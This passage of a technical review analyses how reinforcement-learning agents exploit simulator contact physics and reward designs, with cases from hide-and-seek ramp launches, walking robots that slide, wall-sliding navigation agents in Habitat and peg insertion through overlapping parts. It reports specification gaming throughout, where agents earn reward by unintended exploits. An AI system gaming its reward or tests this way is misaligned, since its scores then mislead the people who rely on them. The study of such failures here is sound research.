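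Two changes to the simulation would distinguish these explanations. If the contacts were too soft, stiffening them with a shorter time constant should stop the exploit. If the cause was a wrong contact normal, stiffer contacts should not stop the exploit, but replacing the jointed wall with a single solid piece should.

### How a seeker might take off

Part of the seekers' launch needs no contact error, because any ramp turns forward motion into upward motion. The agents' unusual way of moving adds to this. A real runner can push up a slope only as hard as friction allows, but the agent's horizontal force does not depend on grip. On a frictionless slope at angle θ, it accelerates up the surface at

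(F/m)·cos θ − g·sin θ,

with F now the agent's own force and m its mass. If F/m is 20 m/s² and the slope is 45 degrees, this comes to 7.2 m/s². After 1 m of slope from a standing start, the agent leaves the ramp at 3.8 m/s and rises 37 cm above the top. A runner on the same slippery ramp would slide back down.

The wall may add a contact artifact. Suppose a seeker gets squeezed between the wall and the sloping face of a ramp and overlaps the ramp by a depth δ. The wall blocks the sideways route, so the engine can separate the bodies only by moving the seeker up. To clear the overlap, the seeker has to rise by

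δ/cos θ,

which is twice the overlap for a slope of 60 degrees and almost six times for 80 degrees. The correction speed increases by the same factor. This would explain why the launch needed "the right angle".

With default settings, though, the effect is weak. A critically damped contact pushes a body out of an overlap δ at a speed of δ/(e·τ), or 0.18 m/s for an overlap of 10 mm. Even six times that speed would lift the seeker only about 6 cm. In an engine that corrects overlap abruptly, the same overlap could throw the seeker much higher.

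MuJoCo's convex relaxation is a stronger candidate, since it can make a sliding body lift off the surface. In its basic form, a seeker that overlaps the ramp while sliding at 4 m/s, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, separates from the surface at up to 2 m/s and flies off, because the contact cannot pull it back. On level ground, a launch at 2 m/s would raise it about 20 cm.

An experimenter could measure each contribution by removing it. Setting the friction coefficient to zero would remove the lift from sliding, and shortening the time constant would weaken the squeeze. Limiting the agent's force to what friction could supply would remove the advantage of pushing without grip. If the launch still happened after the first two changes but not after the third, it would belong with box surfing rather than with contact exploits.

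### Penalties in place of physics repairs

The changes that Baker and colleagues describe affect the reward, not the contact model. The −10 penalty discourages agents from running endlessly. In a simpler version of the game, the quadrant environment, agents also lose reward if they bring an object outside. That version has a single ramp, which no agent can lock, so the hiders would benefit especially from getting rid of it. They learned to pull the ramp into their room and block the doors with boxes.

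The penalty on objects may have steered the hiders towards this defence, but the paper reports no comparison without it. Even if the penalty worked, we would learn little about the cause, because it discourages removing a ramp whether the ramp goes through a wall or over an open boundary. It also wouldn't stop seekers from launching themselves into the fort, since that takes no object out of the arena. For the longer term, Baker and colleagues propose research into ways of generating environments without such behaviours.

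Both ramp exploits could raise reward. A seeker that reaches a closed fort can change its reward from −1 to +1 for every remaining step. A hider team that removes both ramps keeps seekers out of the fort and prevents box surfing, because seekers need a ramp to climb onto a box.

When surfing appeared, the hiders responded by locking all the boxes, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. Getting rid of the two ramps would have been an easier defence if hiders could do it reliably, so removal was probably either rare or difficult in the reported runs, or limited to earlier versions of the environment. OpenAI's post does mention many lessons learned on the way to the final result.

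No published figure shows how often either exploit occurred. In three training runs, Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. These measurements show the shift to box surfing, after which hiders locked more boxes during the preparation phase, but they cannot show a ramp passing through a wall because, as Baker and colleagues note, total movement does not show direction. The reward curve does not fill this gap, since the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered the defence against surfing. Three simple measurements are missing: the share of games in which a ramp ends up outside, the greatest overlap between ramp and wall, and the height seekers reach above the ramp.

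Repeating the training would take a lot of computing. The default model needed 132.3 million games and 34 hours on OpenAI's distributed system to learn to defend against ramps, and box surfing took almost three times as many games. OpenAI has archived the code and plans no updates. In May 2024, someone asked on the project's *Issues* page whether anyone can reproduce the training, and the question is still open.

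An easier test is possible because the release includes saved policies and a program to replay them. Researchers could replay a policy under several contact settings and record how high the seekers fly. The example in the release notes is a quadrant policy, which suits this test. It is a poor guide to ramp removal, however, because its training penalised taking objects outside.

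## Walking robots that slide instead of stepping

Most simulated walking tasks reward a robot for its forward speed, regardless of how it moves. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) describes six locomotion tasks, from a swimmer to a full humanoid, in which the goal is to move forward as quickly as possible. It also describes how agents can get stuck early in training, either standing still or diving forward slowly. Sliding is another way to earn reward without learning to walk. Some slides depend on errors in the physics engine, while others are clumsy gaits that a real machine could copy, and the two can look the same on video.

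### What a reward for speed encourages

Walker2d is a standard task in Gymnasium, a widely used collection of reinforcement learning environments. It simulates a torso on two legs, confined to a vertical plane, in MuJoCo. According to Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page, the reward at each step is

r = 1 + Δx/Δt − 0.001·|a|².

The 1 is a bonus for staying upright, Δx is the distance moved forward in a step of Δt = 0.008 seconds, and a stands for the six motor commands, each between −1 and 1. The formula has no term for the feet, and running all six motors at full power reduces the reward by 0.006, which the walker offsets by moving forward at 6 mm/s.

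An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 8 seconds, but ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 m or leans by more than 1 radian (57 degrees). A walker that falls gets no reward for the remaining steps. One that shuffles at 0.5 m/s for the whole episode gets a reward of about 1,500, while one that runs at 2 m/s and falls after 300 steps gets about 900. Balancing is easier with both feet on the ground, so training can produce a shuffle even if the engine computes friction perfectly.

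When a shuffling walker moves slowly with both feet down, the foot with the lower friction limit, μ·N, slips and the other holds. If the coefficients are equal, the walker has to shift more than half its weight onto one foot before it can slide the other forward. Equally low friction under both feet doesn't change this, but it reduces braking. A body sliding at 2 m/s stops within 23 cm if μ is 0.9 and coasts for 2 m if μ is 0.1. Low friction also weakens the push-off, so very slippery ground suits a slow build-up of speed followed by a long glide.

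Uneven friction makes shuffling easier because one foot slips even under a heavy load. If the slippery foot has coefficient μ₁ and the other has μ₂, the slippery foot slides as long as its share of the weight is below

μ₂/(μ₁ + μ₂).

A robot could gain a similar advantage from friction that depends on direction. Under MuJoCo's friction pyramid, a foot meets 29% less resistance sliding diagonally than sliding along an axis, so the robot could push off along the axis and slide its feet back into place diagonally. Walker2d cannot do this because it moves in a single plane.

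### Two surfaces, one coefficient

Users usually set friction separately for the foot and the floor, and the engine combines the two values. By default, MuJoCo takes the larger one, Bullet multiplies them and PhysX averages them. These defaults are long-standing, but users can override them, so anyone repeating an old experiment should check which version and settings it used. The table gives the combined values for two feet, with coefficients of 0.9 and 1.9, on a floor with a coefficient of 0.7.

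| Rule | Default in | 0.9 foot on 0.7 floor | 1.9 foot on 0.7 floor | Share of weight below which the 0.9 foot slips first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | MuJoCo | 0.90 | 1.90 | 68% |
| Product | Bullet | 0.63 | 1.33 | 68% |
| Average | PhysX | 0.80 | 1.30 | 62% |

The choice of rule matters most when one surface is slippery. If an experimenter imitates ice by lowering the floor's friction coefficient to 0.1 and leaves the foot's at 0.9, the combined coefficient is 0.09 in Bullet and 0.5 in PhysX. In MuJoCo it is still 0.9, so lowering the floor's coefficient has no effect. *When to Waddle* (2026), a comparison of two-legged gaits on slippery ground in MuJoCo, avoids this problem by setting friction for the foot-floor contact itself.

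MuJoCo also lets users give one surface a higher contact priority, so that its contact values replace the other surface's. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoid robots, this made plates slowly rotate in the gripper while the robot walked. The finger pads had priority, so MuJoCo used their low torsional friction of 0.01 and its default contact softness instead of the stiffer values set for the plate. The developers reproduced the slip in a reduced model that tripled the disturbance from walking, and the plate slipped 0.745 mm over 6 seconds. Raising the torsional friction to 0.05 cut this to 0.002 mm, and giving the pads the plate's stiffer values removed the rest. The robot was replaying a demonstration, so the slip did not result from training, but changing settings one at a time shows how to trace a slip to the setting that causes it.

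### Walker2d's mismatched feet

In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Version 5 sets both to 1.9. According to the documentation, the right foot now slides less and therefore needs more force to move. *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the Farama Foundation's release announcement, confirms the change, dates version 2 to 2018, and estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks.

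If the floor's coefficient is no higher than 0.9, MuJoCo's maximum rule applies each foot's own value. The right foot then slides forward while carrying up to 68% of the weight. To bring the left foot forward, the walker has to lift it or put more than 68% of its weight on the right. The easiest gait should therefore be a limp, in which the left foot steps and pushes while the right foot drags. A limp in a trained walker would only weakly support this prediction, because training often produces lopsided gaits even in symmetrical bodies.

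The mismatch in friction between the feet is an error in the robot model, not a contact artifact. MuJoCo computed friction from the values it was given, and a real robot with one rubber sole and one plastic sole could drag its foot in the same way. Setting both coefficients to 1.9 removed the mismatch but did not make the feet more realistic. A foot with a coefficient of 1.9 holds on slopes of up to 62 degrees, while one with 0.9 holds on slopes of up to 42 degrees, which is closer to rubber on dry concrete. Farama describes the robot models, made around 2012, as unrealistic.

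Neither the documentation nor the announcement includes scores or slip distances from before and after the change. Comparing versions 4 and 5 would not isolate the effect of friction, because version 5 also stopped giving the upright bonus to walkers that had already fallen, a fix that Farama says speeds up learning. But version 5 accepts custom robot models, so an experimenter could easily isolate the effect by training walkers with the old and new friction values in otherwise identical conditions and measuring how far each foot slides while it carries weight.

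Version 1 of BipedalWalker, another walking task, raised the ground friction, made the motors stronger and faster, and added ground-contact sensors to the legs, according to rldurham's *BipedalWalker* page. A difference in gait between the versions would be just as hard to attribute to any one change.

### The robot with hooked legs

In the DeepMind post *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They credit the example to *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by the YouTube channel Code Bullet. The post's animation shows a blocky human figure whose legs fold into a W before it slides across the screen on its side.

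The example comes from a hobby video, not a published experiment. Krakovna and colleagues present it as an agent exploiting a simulator bug, but they don't specify the physics engine, reward formula or friction values. Without these details, we can't tell whether the sliding depended on a bug.

A body can slide forward under ordinary friction by swinging part of its mass back and forth. Let M be the mass of the whole robot and m the mass of the swinging part. Friction holds the rest of the body in place as long as the swinging part accelerates by no more than

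μ·g·M/m.

If a third of the robot's mass swings and the friction coefficient μ is 0.4, friction can hold the rest of the body still until the swinging part's acceleration exceeds 11.8 m/s². When the robot jerks that part backwards harder than this, the rest of the body slips forwards. The robot can then stop the swing and bring the part back gently while friction holds the body still. Repeating this cycle moves the robot forward without any steps.

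Hooked legs could also trigger a real simulation artifact. If the legs overlap, the engine has to push them apart, and if it pushed one harder than the other, it would propel the whole body. This may have happened with Sims's jumping creatures.

Measurements could separate these explanations. On level ground, only friction from the floor can change the robot's total horizontal momentum. If the recorded floor forces do not account for the change, it must come from a faulty contact between the legs or another error in the simulation. A rougher check needs only the robot's speed over time and the friction coefficient. Over many cycles, the average upward force from the floor equals the robot's weight, so the average acceleration cannot exceed μ·g. With μ = 0.4, if a robot starts from rest and is moving faster than 20 m/s after 5 seconds, its motion violates Coulomb's law of friction.

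### HalfCheetah on its back

HalfCheetah, another planar task in Gymnasium, simulates a runner with a long body, one front leg and one back leg. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, shows a trained HalfCheetah that moves forward lying on its back. His explanation, which he calls a guess, goes as follows:

1. Random movements reveal that falling forward earns more than standing still, so the policy learns to fall forward consistently.
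2. From there, it discovers that one strong push produces a backflip and slightly more reward.
3. Once it backflips every time, learning to wriggle forward on its back is easier than learning to get up and run.

The task's rules allow this. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, episodes never end early, so an overturned cheetah is not directly penalized and earns the same reward for its speed as an upright one. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the overturned position as irreversible, which fits the last step of Irpan's account. In Walker2d, the limit on the torso's angle would end the episode long before the robot turned upside down.

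*AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes an experiment in which a humanoid learned a similar gait. Batra and colleagues (2024) removed the rule that ends an episode when the robot's torso gets too low. Walking tasks often include this rule to save computing time by stopping an attempt once the robot is falling. Without it, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its feet almost never touched the ground.

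Neither gait requires a contact artifact. A real machine on its back can push with its limbs or swing like a robot with hooked legs. Irpan considers the overturned cheetah a poor local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy cannot improve it even though a very different policy would earn more. He distinguishes this from reward hacking, which he defines as a clever solution that earns more than the intended one. His reading is plausible, although an artifact could have made the wriggling faster. Replaying the policy with stiffer contacts and a shorter time step would show how much of its speed remains.

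*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar failure in another task, Swimmer. The robot can curl up and flail instead of swimming and still earn a return of about 130, so its learning curve looks successful. For HalfCheetah, Henderson and colleagues ran the same algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Runs in which the robot overturned could have contributed to this difference, but the returns don't show whether it was upright. The paper recommends showing the learned behaviour as well as the scores.

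The engine may still influence which gait emerges. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) notes that in Brax, another physics engine, HalfCheetah usually pushes itself along with its back knee, whereas in MuJoCo it typically runs on its feet. The knee gait became more pronounced when each action lasted more physics steps. The two versions of HalfCheetah can differ in more than their contact models, so this comparison alone doesn't show that friction is the cause.

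### Foot slip in recent legged robots

These benchmark robots were never meant to be built, but training entirely in simulation is now a widely used way to develop walking controllers for real robots, according to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026). A gait that relied on unrealistic simulated friction could therefore fail on hardware.

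Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on foot slip in *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*. They trained a policy for a four-legged Unitree B1 robot with an arm in Isaac Gym, which uses PhysX, then ran it in MuJoCo. The robot followed 23 seconds of commands to walk forwards, walk backwards and turn, with the arm held low, in the middle or high.

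In MuJoCo, the robot's feet slid visibly even when it was standing still. The sliding almost disappeared when Liu and colleagues raised impratio from 1, the default, to 100. This setting makes friction stiffer relative to the normal force without changing the friction coefficient.

MuJoCo's target acceleration explains why this works. For friction it only damps the sliding speed, with no spring to pull the foot back to where it stood. A foot under a steady sideways force F, below Coulomb's limit, therefore creeps at roughly

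v = (1 − p)·τ·F/(2·m·i),

where p is the impedance, τ the contact's time constant, m the effective mass at the foot and i the value of impratio. With p = 0.95, τ = 0.02 seconds, a force of 50 N and an effective mass of 5 kg, a foot creeps at 5 mm/s. After 10 seconds it has moved 5 cm. With impratio at 100, it has moved half a millimetre.

The slip did not help the robot follow commands. The table shows the average errors Liu and colleagues report for its forward speed (m/s) and turning speed (rad/s).

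| Arm position and type of error | Isaac Gym | MuJoCo, impratio 1 | MuJoCo, impratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, forward speed | 0.144 | 0.113 | 0.118 |
| Low, turning speed | 0.231 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| Middle, forward speed | 0.144 | 0.123 | 0.109 |
| Middle, turning speed | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.110 |
| High, forward speed | 0.163 | 0.123 | 0.112 |
| High, turning speed | 0.114 | 0.122 | 0.118 |

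Removing the slip reduced five of the six errors in MuJoCo and slightly increased the sixth. The differences are small and the table gives no spread across repeated runs, so they could be noise. But the results give no sign that slipping would have increased the training reward, which depended partly on following speed commands. The slip is a contact artifact caused by a known setting rather than a contact exploit, because the policy had never encountered MuJoCo before the test and training could not have selected MuJoCo's slip.

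Under Coulomb's law, a foot does not slide at all while the sideways force on it is below the friction limit. For hard feet on a hard floor, an impratio of 100 is therefore closer to the law than the default, and Liu and colleagues seem too harsh in dismissing the low errors at that setting as the product of unrealistic traction. They are right, however, that the lower errors don't show that the policy itself is robust.

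Liu and colleagues also blame the abrupt contact forces in PhysX for Isaac Gym's turning error of 0.231 rad/s with the arm low. The real robot did not oscillate persistently in that pose as the simulated one did. This supports their explanation, but they did not test it by changing a PhysX setting.

Slip can affect a robot's behaviour more directly when a controller plans inside the engine. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) describes a controller that repeatedly simulates the robot's next movements in MuJoCo and adjusts them to reduce a cost. With the default contact settings, the simulated feet often slipped, and the plans were jerky and hard for the real robot to follow. To reduce slipping, the researchers raised the impratio setting from 1 to 100, which increased the time for one round of planning on a four-legged robot from about 10 to 20 milliseconds.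 They found that moderate penetration of the ground in simulation caused no trouble on the real robot. The slipping is close to a contact exploit, since the controller optimised its movements against a faulty model, but it involved no training, and the paper does not show that slipping lowered the cost.

None of these teams retrained a walking policy with only one contact setting changed, so their experiments don't show that a contact artifact caused any policy to learn to slip. The teams also didn't trace scuffing or stomping to a contact setting.

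A policy's failure in a second engine is even weaker evidence, because the cause may be unrelated to contact. In *SKooP* (2026), a method for training legged robots, policies trained in Isaac Gym failed in MuJoCo because Isaac Gym had set the inertia of the motors' rotors to zero by default. The failure alone might have suggested a problem with foot contact.

Many developers discourage slip without looking for its cause. The reward in *PGTT* (2025), a method for walking over rough terrain, includes a foot-slip term that counts each foot's horizontal speed only while the foot is touching the ground. The published table gives this term a weight of 0.1, without the minus sign it uses for other penalties. Taken literally, this would reward slipping, so the code presumably subtracts the term. A slip penalty can suppress an exploit, but it also makes errors in the engine's friction harder to notice,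 because the policy no longer slips.

Another approach is to vary the contact model during training, so that a policy cannot depend on one version of it. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies MuJoCo's contact time constant between 0.02 and 0.4 seconds to imitate soft ground. A foot sinks 400 times as deep at the upper value as at the lower one, according to the formula for resting depth. For a body resting under its own weight at an impedance of 0.95, the depth is about 8 cm instead of 0.2 mm. The creep formula implies that a loaded foot also creeps 20 times as fast. Liu and colleagues varied the friction coefficient along with other properties in training, but varying that coefficient alone would leave creep below Coulomb's limit almost unchanged.

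*TactileStep* (2026), a method for controlling how a humanoid's soles meet the ground, instead gives the policy only contact information that sensors on the real robot can also supply, such as the normal force and the contact area, because signals specific to the simulator transfer unreliably. The reward still uses other simulated quantities, so training can still favour a movement that earns reward because of an error in the physics engine.

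Developers can also use recordings from a real robot to correct the simulator. *Contact-UAN* (2026) first estimates how deep each foot sits in the simulated ground, because starting a replay at the wrong depth can give the simulated robot a push that the real one never received. It then trains a network to correct the simulation. On recordings of a running humanoid that were not used in training, the correction reduced the mismatch between simulated and recorded joint positions by 69.2%. Motor errors also affect joint positions, so the figure does not show how much of the original mismatch came from the feet.

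## Navigation agents that slide along walls

Robots learning to navigate buildings have also benefited from sliding in simulation, though along walls rather than floors. The sliding came from a deliberate rule, not a friction value, in Habitat, Meta's simulator for training agents in 3D scans of real interiors. When an agent drove into a wall, Habitat moved it along the wall, whereas a real robot stopped. In *Are We Making Real Progress in Simulated Environments?*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) ran the same policies in a real room and in a scan of that room to find out whether simulated scores predict real ones.

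### The sliding rule

The task was point-goal navigation. The agent receives camera images and the direction and distance of a goal. At each step it moves 25 cm forward, turns left or right by a fixed angle, or stops. It succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal.

Habitat handles these moves with a navigation mesh instead of computing contact forces. The mesh maps the places where the agent, an upright cylinder, can stand without touching anything. Its edge runs about one agent radius from the walls, so the simulator only has to keep the cylinder's centre on the mesh. AI Habitat's documentation page *esp::nav::PathFinder class* describes a function that takes the start and intended end of a move and returns the reachable point closest to the intended end.

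Along a straight wall, the function drops the blocked part of a move and keeps the rest. The closest point on a straight edge lies at a right angle from the intended end, so the agent loses only the part of the move that points into the wall. A move of length s at an angle θ to the wall becomes a move of

s·cos θ

along it, and the lost part is s·sin θ. If an agent that already touches a wall steps 25 cm into it at 30 degrees, Habitat drops 12.5 cm and moves the agent 21.7 cm along the wall, 87% of a free step. A robot that stops on contact would not move at all. At 10 degrees the agent keeps 24.6 cm, and only a head-on step leaves it where it was.

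An agent can shorten its route by cutting through the corner of an obstacle. Suppose it touches one side of a square obstacle 10 cm before the corner and takes a 25 cm step into the obstacle at 45 degrees. The step would end in free space beyond the next side. If the function's search reaches around the corner, the closest reachable point is that intended endpoint, and Habitat puts the agent there. The agent has then moved 25 cm through the obstacle, while the shortest legal route is 29.3 cm. Kadian and colleagues report shortcuts of this kind around small obstacles.

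### A design choice from video games

*Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020) traces sliding to game engines, where it gives players smoother control. According to *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), a paper on evaluating agents that search for objects, four other simulators allowed sliding by default: MINOS, DeepMind Lab, AI2-THOR and the first version of Gibson.

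In Meta's *habitat_sim / simulator.py*, a setting called allow_sliding selects one of two functions, one with sliding and one without. Habitat can also run Bullet to simulate moving objects, but the code applies the agent's move, with or without sliding, before it advances the physics. The sliding rule doesn't use contact stiffness or solver passes, so a more accurate force solver wouldn't change it. Like the movement force behind box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the rule worked as its designers had specified.

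Sliding along a wall is physically plausible. Under Coulomb's law, a body pushed at 30 degrees to a wall slides along it unless the friction coefficient exceeds 1.73. The real robot stopped because its bump sensors halted it, not because friction held it. Habitat's sliding is unrealistic because the agent meets no resistance and sometimes passes through a corner.

### Why a reward for short paths leads to the wall

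Researchers usually score navigation by success weighted by path length, or SPL. For one attempt it is

SPL = S·L₀/max(L, L₀),

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L₀ is the length of the shortest route and L is the distance the agent travelled. An agent that reaches the goal in 10 m when 8 m would have been enough scores 0.8. Kadian and colleagues describe SPL as the metric their agents optimise.

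Habitat measured the path length L as the sum of the straight-line distances between the agent's positions at successive steps. In the corner example, this method counts 25 cm for a 29.3 cm route, so the path appears 15% shorter than the shortest legal path. The undercount offsets detours elsewhere and raises the score.

Even without such shortcuts, the shortest route round an obstacle touches its corners, so rewarding short paths encourages a policy to move close to walls whatever the collision rule. If contact stops the robot, a small steering error wastes a move and requires at least one turn, so the policy does better if it leaves a margin. If the robot can slide along the wall, it avoids most of this delay and has less reason to leave a margin.

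Sliding can also save actions. Habitat's list of settings, *CONFIG KEYS*, includes a reward equal to the decrease in distance to the goal after each action. Over an attempt, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever the route, so designers often add a small penalty per action to discourage wasted actions. An agent touching a wall and facing 10 degrees into it can use one action to turn parallel to the wall, or it can slide and lose 1.5% of each forward step. Sliding takes fewer actions for the first 16 m of wall. At 30 degrees, this holds for only about 1.6 m, which is still enough to get past many pieces of furniture.

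### Nine policies in a real room and its scan

Kadian and colleagues used a LoCoBot, a small wheeled research robot, in a 6.5 by 10 metre room. They arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts of increasing difficulty, scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat. A laser scanner on the robot tracked its position with an average error of about 7 cm, well below the 20 cm threshold for success.

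The researchers trained nine policies entirely in simulation, each for 500 million steps in 72 other scanned environments. Three policies received colour images, three received depth images, and three received depth estimated from colour by a network. In each group, one policy trained with sliding and perfectly accurate movements. The other two trained without sliding and with random movement errors, one at full strength, based on measurements of a real robot, and one at half strength.

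Each policy drove five routes three times in each layout. This made 405 runs on the robot, which took 40.5 hours, and another 405 in simulation. Kadian and colleagues averaged each policy's scores in simulation and in reality, then computed the Pearson correlation between the two averages across the nine policies. The correlation is 1 when the simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line and near 0 when they have no linear relationship.

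The correlation for success rate was 0.18 with sliding on and 0.844 with sliding off. For SPL, it rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of policy pairs that simulation ranked in the wrong order fell from nine of 36 to five.

### How much of the rise came from sliding

Sliding is the only setting that differs between the test that gave 0.18 and the one that gave 0.844. Kadian and colleagues present the rise as the result of optimising the simulator's settings. They searched 22 combinations, with sliding on or off and eleven strengths of movement error, and the best combination had no movement error, just like the original test. They had also adapted the robot's size, its camera, the turning angle and the limits on steps and collisions, but these changes applied to both tests.

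The size of the effect is less certain than its cause. With sliding on, the correlation for SPL was highest when movement errors were at 0.4 of full strength, so comparing against that setting would have narrowed the gap somewhat. Kadian and colleagues also used the same nine policies and real runs both to choose the best combination and to compute its correlation.

Nine points leave a wide margin of error. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of −0.55 to 0.75 for the first success correlation and 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. Because both correlations use the same policies and the same real runs, the evidence for a difference between them is stronger than the overlapping intervals suggest, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

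The first figure is low partly because of a ceiling effect. With sliding on, all but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run, so their simulated scores were too similar to predict their widely varying success on the robot. Turning sliding off made the simulated task harder and spread the scores out. Even then, the simulation predicted only a policy's average performance, not whether it would do well on a particular route.

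### Did the policies learn to slide?

Kadian and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to cheat. The agents' scores support this less clearly than the correlations suggest. The table gives the average SPL of each training group's three policies, calculated from the published results.

| Training | Simulation with sliding | Simulation without sliding | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding, no movement errors | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
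| Without sliding, half-strength errors | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Without sliding, full-strength errors | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Sliding increased the score of the policies trained with it by 0.20, and the score of the policies trained with full-strength errors but without sliding by 0.18. Most of the benefit was therefore available to any policy that collided with obstacles, whether or not training had favored collisions.

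The three policies that trained with sliding did as well on the robot as the group that trained with full-strength movement errors. Among the policies that used colour images, the one that trained with sliding did best, scoring 0.61 against 0.44 and 0.33. These results don't fit Kadian and colleagues' statement that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", though that may be true of a single shortcut through a corner. The comparison can't isolate the effect of training with sliding, because every policy that trained without it also trained with movement errors.

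### Training with and without sliding

Organisers and researchers soon began to turn sliding off. The Habitat Challenge, a yearly competition, did so in 2020, and *Integrating Egocentric Localization* retrained its policy for the new settings. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) also turned sliding off, citing the correlation study.

Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) report in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* that Habitat still enables sliding by default, although researchers broadly agree that users should disable it. Most of the published code they checked disables it. One exception is the code for FGPrompt, a method whose small network had nearly matched the performance of a much larger one.

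Monaci and colleagues trained agents with and without sliding to test whether it explained that result. In their task, the agent receives a photograph taken at the goal instead of a direction, and must stop within 1 m of that spot. It earns 10 points for success plus the decrease in its distance to the goal, minus 0.01 per step. Saving twenty steps adds only 0.2 points, so sliding helps mainly by keeping the agent from getting stuck before it reaches the goal.

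The table gives success rates in percent for two agents. The first uses FGPrompt's small image network and learns everything from reward. The second, DEBiT, uses a larger network that was pretrained to estimate the relative position of two camera views and stays fixed during navigation training.

| Training and test | FGPrompt's network | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with sliding | 83.6 | 90.5 |
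| Trained with sliding, tested without | 54.6 | 59.5 |
| Trained with sliding, then further trained and tested without | 65.7 | 79.6 |
| Trained and tested without sliding | 31.7 | 81.7 |

DEBiT provides the better evidence that agents learn to rely on sliding during training. The agent trained with sliding loses 31 points when sliding is switched off, and ends up 22 points below the agent trained without it. Both agents use the same component to compare images, so the gap most likely comes from how they learned to move. Monaci and colleagues found that agents trained with sliding mostly failed by running out of time, often far from the goal and stuck against an obstacle.

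An agent may get stuck because it learned to seek out walls when grazing them increased its reward, or because it never learned to avoid them when contact carried no penalty. Only the first is a contact exploit in the strict sense. Meta's code attaches a collision flag to every observation, so an experimenter could count contacts during training. A rising share of steps against walls, in places where a collision-free route was just as short, would suggest an exploit.

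The small network did better without sliding when it had first trained with sliding. The agent trained with sliding reached 54.6% when tested without it, before any further training, compared with 31.7% for the agent trained without sliding from the start. Another 100 million training steps without sliding brought the first agent to 65.7%. Extra training may account for some of that increase, but not for the 23-point lead the agent already had.

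Monaci and colleagues suggest that an agent that stops at every wall seldom gets close to the goal, so it rarely sees the views it needs to learn to recognise the place. They tested this by freezing each small image network and training a new output layer to estimate the goal's relative position. The estimates were accurate to within 2 m and 20 degrees 41.6% of the time with the network trained with sliding, and 31.9% of the time with the one trained without it. When they kept only the image network trained with sliding and retrained the rest of the agent without sliding, the agent succeeded in 38.5% of attempts, still better than the 31.7% for an agent trained entirely without sliding.

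The published tables don't include the spread across repeated training runs, so small differences such as this last one could be due to chance. The larger ones suggest that sliding can serve as an easier first stage for an agent that has to learn to see and move at the same time. DEBiT, which was already good at comparing images, gained nothing from such a stage. The DEBiT agent trained first with sliding and then without it still scored 2 points lower than the one trained without sliding throughout.

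## Peg insertion through overlapping parts

When a robot inserts a peg into a hole, the clearance (the difference in width between the hole and the peg) is often a fraction of a millimetre. Physics engines can let solid bodies overlap by about as much, so a simulated peg can enter a hole that it would miss in reality, with part of its side inside the socket wall.

In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to stop policies from learning to exploit overlap between simulated parts. They trained a simulated Franka robot arm to insert pegs and gears, and gave less weight to episodes in which the parts overlapped. They then ran the policies on a real arm, where parts cannot overlap.

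### A gap smaller than the overlap

The pegs in IndustReal are 8, 12 and 16 mm wide, with clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. If these are differences in diameter, as they are for the gears, a centred peg has only 0.25 to 0.3 mm of free space on each side. A round, upright peg fits only if its axis lies within half the clearance c of the hole's axis. If the engine tolerates an overlap of depth δ, the limit grows to

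c/2 + δ.

If a peg is 0.5 mm narrower than its hole and the simulator lets the two overlap by 1 mm, the peg can be up to 1.25 mm off-center and still go in, five times the 0.25 mm that a real hole allows.

The extra room helps because the policy doesn't know exactly where the hole is. To imitate imperfect cameras, Tang and colleagues add a random error of up to 1 mm to the target position that the policy observes. If the errors are uniform along both horizontal axes and the policy lowers the peg straight onto the observed position, the peg is within 0.25 mm of the true centre in only 5% of attempts, but within 1.25 mm in 97%. The policy therefore usually has to feel its way to the hole when the walls are solid, but hardly needs to search when the parts can overlap by 1 mm. This calculation ignores that the walls can push a slightly misplaced peg towards the centre.

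Nothing in the basic reward discourages the shortcut. At each step, the policy earns

−10·log(average distance),

where the distance runs from points on the peg to the surface the peg would have if fully inserted. This depends on where the peg is, not on how it got there. If the logarithm is natural, reducing the average distance from 10 mm to 1 mm adds 23 points per step, more than twice the one-off bonus of 10 for success.

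The success test also checks only position. The bottom of the peg must be within 3 mm of the bottom of the hole, and reference points on the two parts must be within 10 cm of each other. A peg with its side 1 mm inside the wall meets both conditions.

### Contacts from signed distance fields

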